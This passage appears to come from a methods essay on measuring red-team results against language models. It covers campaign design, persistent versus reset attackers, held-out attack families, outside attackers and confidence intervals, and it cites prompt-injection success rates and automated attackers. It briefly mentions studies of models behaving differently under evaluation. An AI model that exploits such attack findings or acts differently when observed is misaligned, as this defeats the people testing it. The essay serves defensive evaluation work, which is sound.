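A fresh start requires wiping everything the attacker has learned during the campaign, including its notes, its library and any running scores. The main drawback is that the attacker has to learn the same things again in each campaign. Comparing defences takes especially many runs, because the results for both defences vary. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 60 percent of the time with the answer in a mock tool call, compared with 43 percent for a layout that put only the instructions in the system message. Even with 18 runs for each layout, the 95 percent interval for that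 17-point difference ran from −2 to 38.

### Dividing 300 cases between campaigns

Suppose a team can afford to attack 300 cases. If it runs c campaigns of m cases each, the variance of the overall success rate in the two-state model is

(0.118 + 0.081/m) / c

The 0.118 is the variance between campaigns, which arises because the attacker finds its strategy in some campaigns and not in others. The 0.081 is the average variance of a single result within a campaign. Running longer campaigns shrinks only the second term, which is already small, while running more campaigns shrinks both.

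| Design | Standard deviation of the measured rate | Expected rate if the strategy takes 20 cases to find |
|---|---|---|
| One campaign of 300 | 0.34 | 26.0% |
| Ten campaigns of 30 | 0.11 | 12.5% |
| Thirty campaigns of 10 | 0.065 | 5.0% |

Thirty short campaigns are clearly best in the middle column, which assumes that an attacker who finds the strategy does so immediately. In the last column, the attacker needs 20 cases to work out the strategy. A campaign of 10 cases ends before it can do so, and the team gets a precise measurement of a much weaker attacker.

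The team could treat the early cases as practice and, in ten campaigns of 30 cases, score only the last 10 of each. The expected rate would again be 27.5 percent, and the standard deviation would rise only from 0.110 to 0.112, because the discarded cases added little precision. Gros and Gleave's practice questions served the same purpose. The team should use a pilot campaign to decide how much practice the attacker needs, then fix the number before the scored campaigns so that it can't choose the cutoff that gives the result it prefers.

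### How many clean campaigns are enough

If no campaign breaks the system, the team can apply the reasoning behind the rule of three to whole campaigns. This gives an upper limit, with 95 percent confidence, on the chance that a campaign breaks the system at least once.

After one campaign in which the attacker fails, the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the chance that the next campaign succeeds is 95 percent, which rules out very little. The limit falls to 63 percent after three failed campaigns and 26 percent after ten. Getting it down to 5 percent takes 59 campaigns, all of them failures.

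A budget of 300 cases allows only about five cases in each of 59 campaigns, probably too few for the attacker to learn much. Campaigns of 30 cases each would require 1,770 case runs. All 59 campaigns could use the same 30 cases, since nothing carries over between campaigns, but the conclusion would then apply only to those cases. The team also needs a positive control to show that campaigns of this length can break a system with a known weakness.

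### A reset attacker beside the persistent one

To measure how much memory contributes, a team can run the same attacker on the same cases with its memory wiped before each one. Both versions should get the same number of attempts per case. The difference between their success rates is the effect of carrying lessons from one case to the next.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) applies this design to the memory of the AI agent under attack. It runs each attack on an agent starting fresh and on one with an accumulated history, so differences in difficulty between attacks cancel out. The history raised the attack success rate by 35.1 percentage points for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with a 95 percent interval of 30.6 to 39.5, but by only 0.4 points for Llama-3.3-70B.

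When a test compares a persistent attacker with a reset one, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the persistent side. Suppose the reset attacker never has time to find the general strategy and succeeds on 5 percent of cases. Fifty reset cases would measure that rate with a standard error of about 3 points, while ten persistent campaigns of 30 cases each have a standard error of 11. The standard error of the difference is 11.4 points, and running 300 reset cases would lower it only to 11.1. A team should therefore keep the reset side small and spend the rest of its budget on persistent campaigns. The comparison doesn't show which lessons helped, or whether they would help against a different system.

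Resetting the attacker's memory between test cases shows how well each case holds up on its own. But people who attack deployed systems publish what works, copy one another and keep notes, which is a good reason not to use the reset attacker's score as a forecast. Testing with a persistent attacker shows what someone with accumulated experience can do.

A developer needs results from both attackers to decide what to repair. If the persistent attacker breaks 60 percent of cases and the reset attacker breaks 55 percent, lessons carried over from earlier cases matter little, and the system probably has many weaknesses that are easy to find separately. If the reset attacker instead breaks only 5 percent, a few shared lessons account for most of the failures, and blocking them could help a lot.

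The same objection applies to fresh starts between campaigns, since real attackers keep accumulating knowledge. But repeated fresh starts let a developer estimate the danger from attackers pooling what they learn. Suppose ten groups work independently and share their findings. If each has a 30 percent chance of discovering the general strategy, there is a 97 percent chance that at least one does, and then all ten can use it. The two-state model's 80 percent success rate for campaigns that find the strategy would be a better guide to this threat than its 27.5 percent average.

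A report should give the results of the best campaigns as well as the average. Gros and Gleave report both the average and the 75th percentile of their runs. For GPT-5.4 with the mock tool call, the average was 60 percent and the 75th percentile was 97 percent.

### Random order

Shuffling the cases separately for each campaign evens out the effect of their order, and it takes almost no extra work if the team is already repeating campaigns. It also lets the team see how fast the attacker learns. With a fixed order, a rise in the success rate towards the end could mean that the later cases were easier. Over many shuffled campaigns, the early and late cases are equally difficult on average, so a rise is good evidence of learning.

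In OpenAI's ten-scenario exercise, GPT-Red chose its next case. A team that shuffles the cases can't also allow the attacker to choose. Choosing well is part of what makes a real attacker dangerous, so a team may want to measure that skill in a separate exercise.

### Holding out whole attack families

Suppose a developer has 300 attack prompts, 30 from each of ten families. If it holds out 60 at random, about 24 prompts from every family remain for training, and a defence that has only learned to recognise those ten families could pass the test easily. If it holds out two complete families instead, the test still has 60 prompts, but none of them shares its main idea with the training prompts.

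The developer then has to either release a model that has never been trained against two known attack families, or train on them after the test and release a version that the test didn't measure. Two families are also a very small sample of possible attacks. Rotating the held-out pair until every family has been held out once would take five training runs.

Testers also have to decide where one family ends and the next begins. Anthropic's comparison of Anvil with human testers showed how much a conclusion can depend on that grouping. Kaur recommends reporting the gap in attack success between known and held-out families alongside the main result. A large gap would be strong evidence of overfitting, but a small one doesn't rule out a weakness to a new kind of attack, because even carefully grouped held-out families are ones that people already know about.

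### A final attacker from outside the training process

A developer should run the final test with an attacker that was not used to train the defence. This addresses the main doubt about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI both trained and tested against GPT-Red.

The second attacker has to be strong, which makes this expensive. Attackers based on weaker Gemini models found almost nothing against Gemini 4 Argon, so using one as the final test would have been falsely reassuring. It also helps to build the second attacker on a different underlying model, because attackers built on the same one probably produce similar attacks. Gros and Gleave used three attacker models from different companies, none of which was among their seven targets.

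An outside attacker stops being independent once the developer repairs the weaknesses it found, because it has then influenced the defence too. The next final test needs a different attacker. Kaur suggests that independent bodies maintain held-out test sets under controlled access, and argues that only independent evaluation can address the developer's conflict of interest. An outside body could keep an attacker private in the same way, though it would have to keep improving that attacker.

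### Rationed feedback and retired cases

Developers need transcripts to repair a weakness, but detailed feedback lets them fit the defence to the test. They can therefore use two sets of cases. They see everything about the open set, while someone else runs the closed set and reports only whether each version passed. The Ladder and Thresholdout are more elaborate ways to limit feedback from a closed set.

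With 300 independent cases and fixed attacks, giving the team ten pass-or-fail answers widens the worst-case margin of error from about 8 to 13 points, which is acceptable. The bigger problem is that the team can't tell from a failure on the closed set what to fix. If no case in the open set exposes the weakness, the team will eventually have to look at some closed cases.

Once the developer has used a case to guide a repair, they should retire it from the test. Retired cases are still useful in static replay, to check that a later change hasn't undone the repair.

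Retiring only the cases that exposed failures would make the remaining test too easy. Suppose fixed attacks succeed on 60 of 300 cases, and the developer removes those 60. The attacks failed on the other 240, so retesting the unchanged system would give an attack success rate close to zero. To avoid this, the developer can divide the cases into random batches in advance and retire every case in a batch once that batch is opened, including the cases the system passed.

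Six batches of 50 would cover six rounds of repair, but each round's score would be uncertain by about 11 percentage points at a 20 percent success rate. Further rounds would need new cases, which may be easier or harder than the old ones, as happened with the rebuilt ImageNet. Running the previous version of the system on the new cases too would separate a change in difficulty from a change in the defence.

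### Analyzing results by campaign

Repeated campaigns give accurate error bars only if the analysis treats each campaign as a unit. One method is the cluster bootstrap. A program randomly draws as many campaigns as the team ran, allowing repeats, and calculates the overall success rate across all the cases in them. It repeats this process thousands of times, and the range containing the middle 95 percent of the rates is the 95 percent confidence interval.

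Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2025) used a two-stage version in *BountyBench*, a cybersecurity test with 40 software flaws from 25 code repositories. Each of their 10,000 draws picked 25 repositories, then picked flaws within each one. This preserves the connection between flaws in the same repository, which may be easy or hard for the same reasons.

The procedure treats the choice of repositories and flaws as the only source of randomness, so it ignores chance variation between runs of the same agent. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) has a similar limit because it runs each combination of model and defence once per test instance and resamples the 90 cases. Such intervals show how the results might change with different cases. With a learning attacker, chance differences between campaigns may matter far more, so the red team has to resample campaigns. If all the campaigns attack the same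 cases, it should resample the cases as well.

The choice of unit can greatly change the width of a confidence interval. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that resampling single correlated results understates the variance just as the ordinary formula does. For some of its measurements, only an overall rate from 670 responses to 52 prompts remained, so the paper used a Wilson interval with an n of 52, which is about 3.6 times as wide as one with an n of 670. A red team that kept only its totals could likewise use the number of campaigns as n.

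The beta-binomial model is the main alternative. If its curve of campaign success rates has parameters a and b, the average rate is a/(a + b) and the correlation within a campaign is

ρ = 1/(a + b + 1)

The analyst chooses a and b to fit the number of successes in each campaign. Kaur notes that an exact binomial formula can't be used instead, because it requires a whole number of independent trials and an effective sample size usually isn't a whole number. But the assumed curve can be badly wrong about clean campaigns, as the two-state model showed.

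Neither method works well with only a few campaigns, because both estimate the spread between campaigns from the ones that were run. In the two-state model, three campaigns all miss the strategy 34 percent of the time. The bootstrap would then resample only campaigns that missed it and give a narrow interval around 5 percent, and the beta-binomial model would estimate a ρ near zero. With ten campaigns, the chance that all of them miss it falls to 2.8 percent. Even when the sample is typical, the bootstrap understates the standard error, by about 18 percent with three campaigns and 5 percent with ten.

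Rare successes make this worse. In *BountyBench*, two of the eight agents found no flaws when searching without hints. Every resample of their results contains only failures, so the bootstrap interval shrinks to zero, even though 40 independent failures would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 7 percent.

*Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) used 20 clusters. For one effect on harmful answers, the ordinary test gave a p-value of 0.025, but the cluster bootstrap gave 0.18 because some resamples contained almost no harmful answers, which made the calculation unstable. The paper relies on the 0.025, noting that the effect kept the same direction in 99.5 percent of resamples. This choice is defensible, but a result that depends this much on the method is weak support for a safety claim.

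Even a sound confidence interval accounts only for the kinds of variation present in the sample. *Beyond Detection* (2026) keeps all variants of each of its 20 scenario families together when resampling, but still warns that its intervals are not guarantees about deployment.

### What a report should state

Readers need six facts to judge how far a red-team result generalises. The last column applies the list to OpenAI's ten-scenario exercise, in which GPT-Red attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini.

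| A report should state | Why it matters | OpenAI's ten-scenario exercise |
|---|---|---|
| The trial unit | It determines the sample size | Successful attacks on ten scenarios, counted against the computation used |
| The memory rules | They determine which results depend on one another | Lessons pass between scenarios, in an unspecified form |
| The number of fresh starts | It shows how well the report can measure luck | Three, with the range shown |
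| The order of the cases | It affects which cases benefit from learning | The attacker chooses |
| Prior use of the cases | Earlier use can bias the score | Held out from training; any earlier testing is unspecified |
| The attacker's role in training | The defence may be fitted to it | Earlier versions of GPT-Red helped train OpenAI's main models from GPT-5.2 on |

OpenAI's description does fairly well on this list. Its biggest gap concerns the last row. OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of its past models but doesn't specify whether GPT-5.4 mini was one of them. If it was, GPT-Red may have learned that model's weaknesses before the exercise began, which would make its lead over the untrained GPT-5.5 attacker larger than it would be against an unfamiliar target.

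Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, including the trial unit, the correlation within clusters and the attacker's success rate on a positive control. None of them covers the order of the cases, their prior use or the attacker's role in training. A developer could fill in every statistical field correctly and still omit that it had tuned the defence on the same cases. Kaur also recommends that developers register their sampling plan and decision criteria before the test. The plan should include the number of campaigns, because a developer that can keep adding campaigns, or report only the best one, can make almost any system look safe.

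The meaning of short verbal comparisons in safety reports also depends on these details. In its summary of tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says the model performed about as well as Mythos 5 in multi-turn conversations. If there were hundreds of conversations and the attacker started fresh in each, "about as well" could be a fairly precise finding. If one attacker carried its lessons through all the conversations with each model, the comparison would rest on a single campaign per model, and the similar results could be due to luck.
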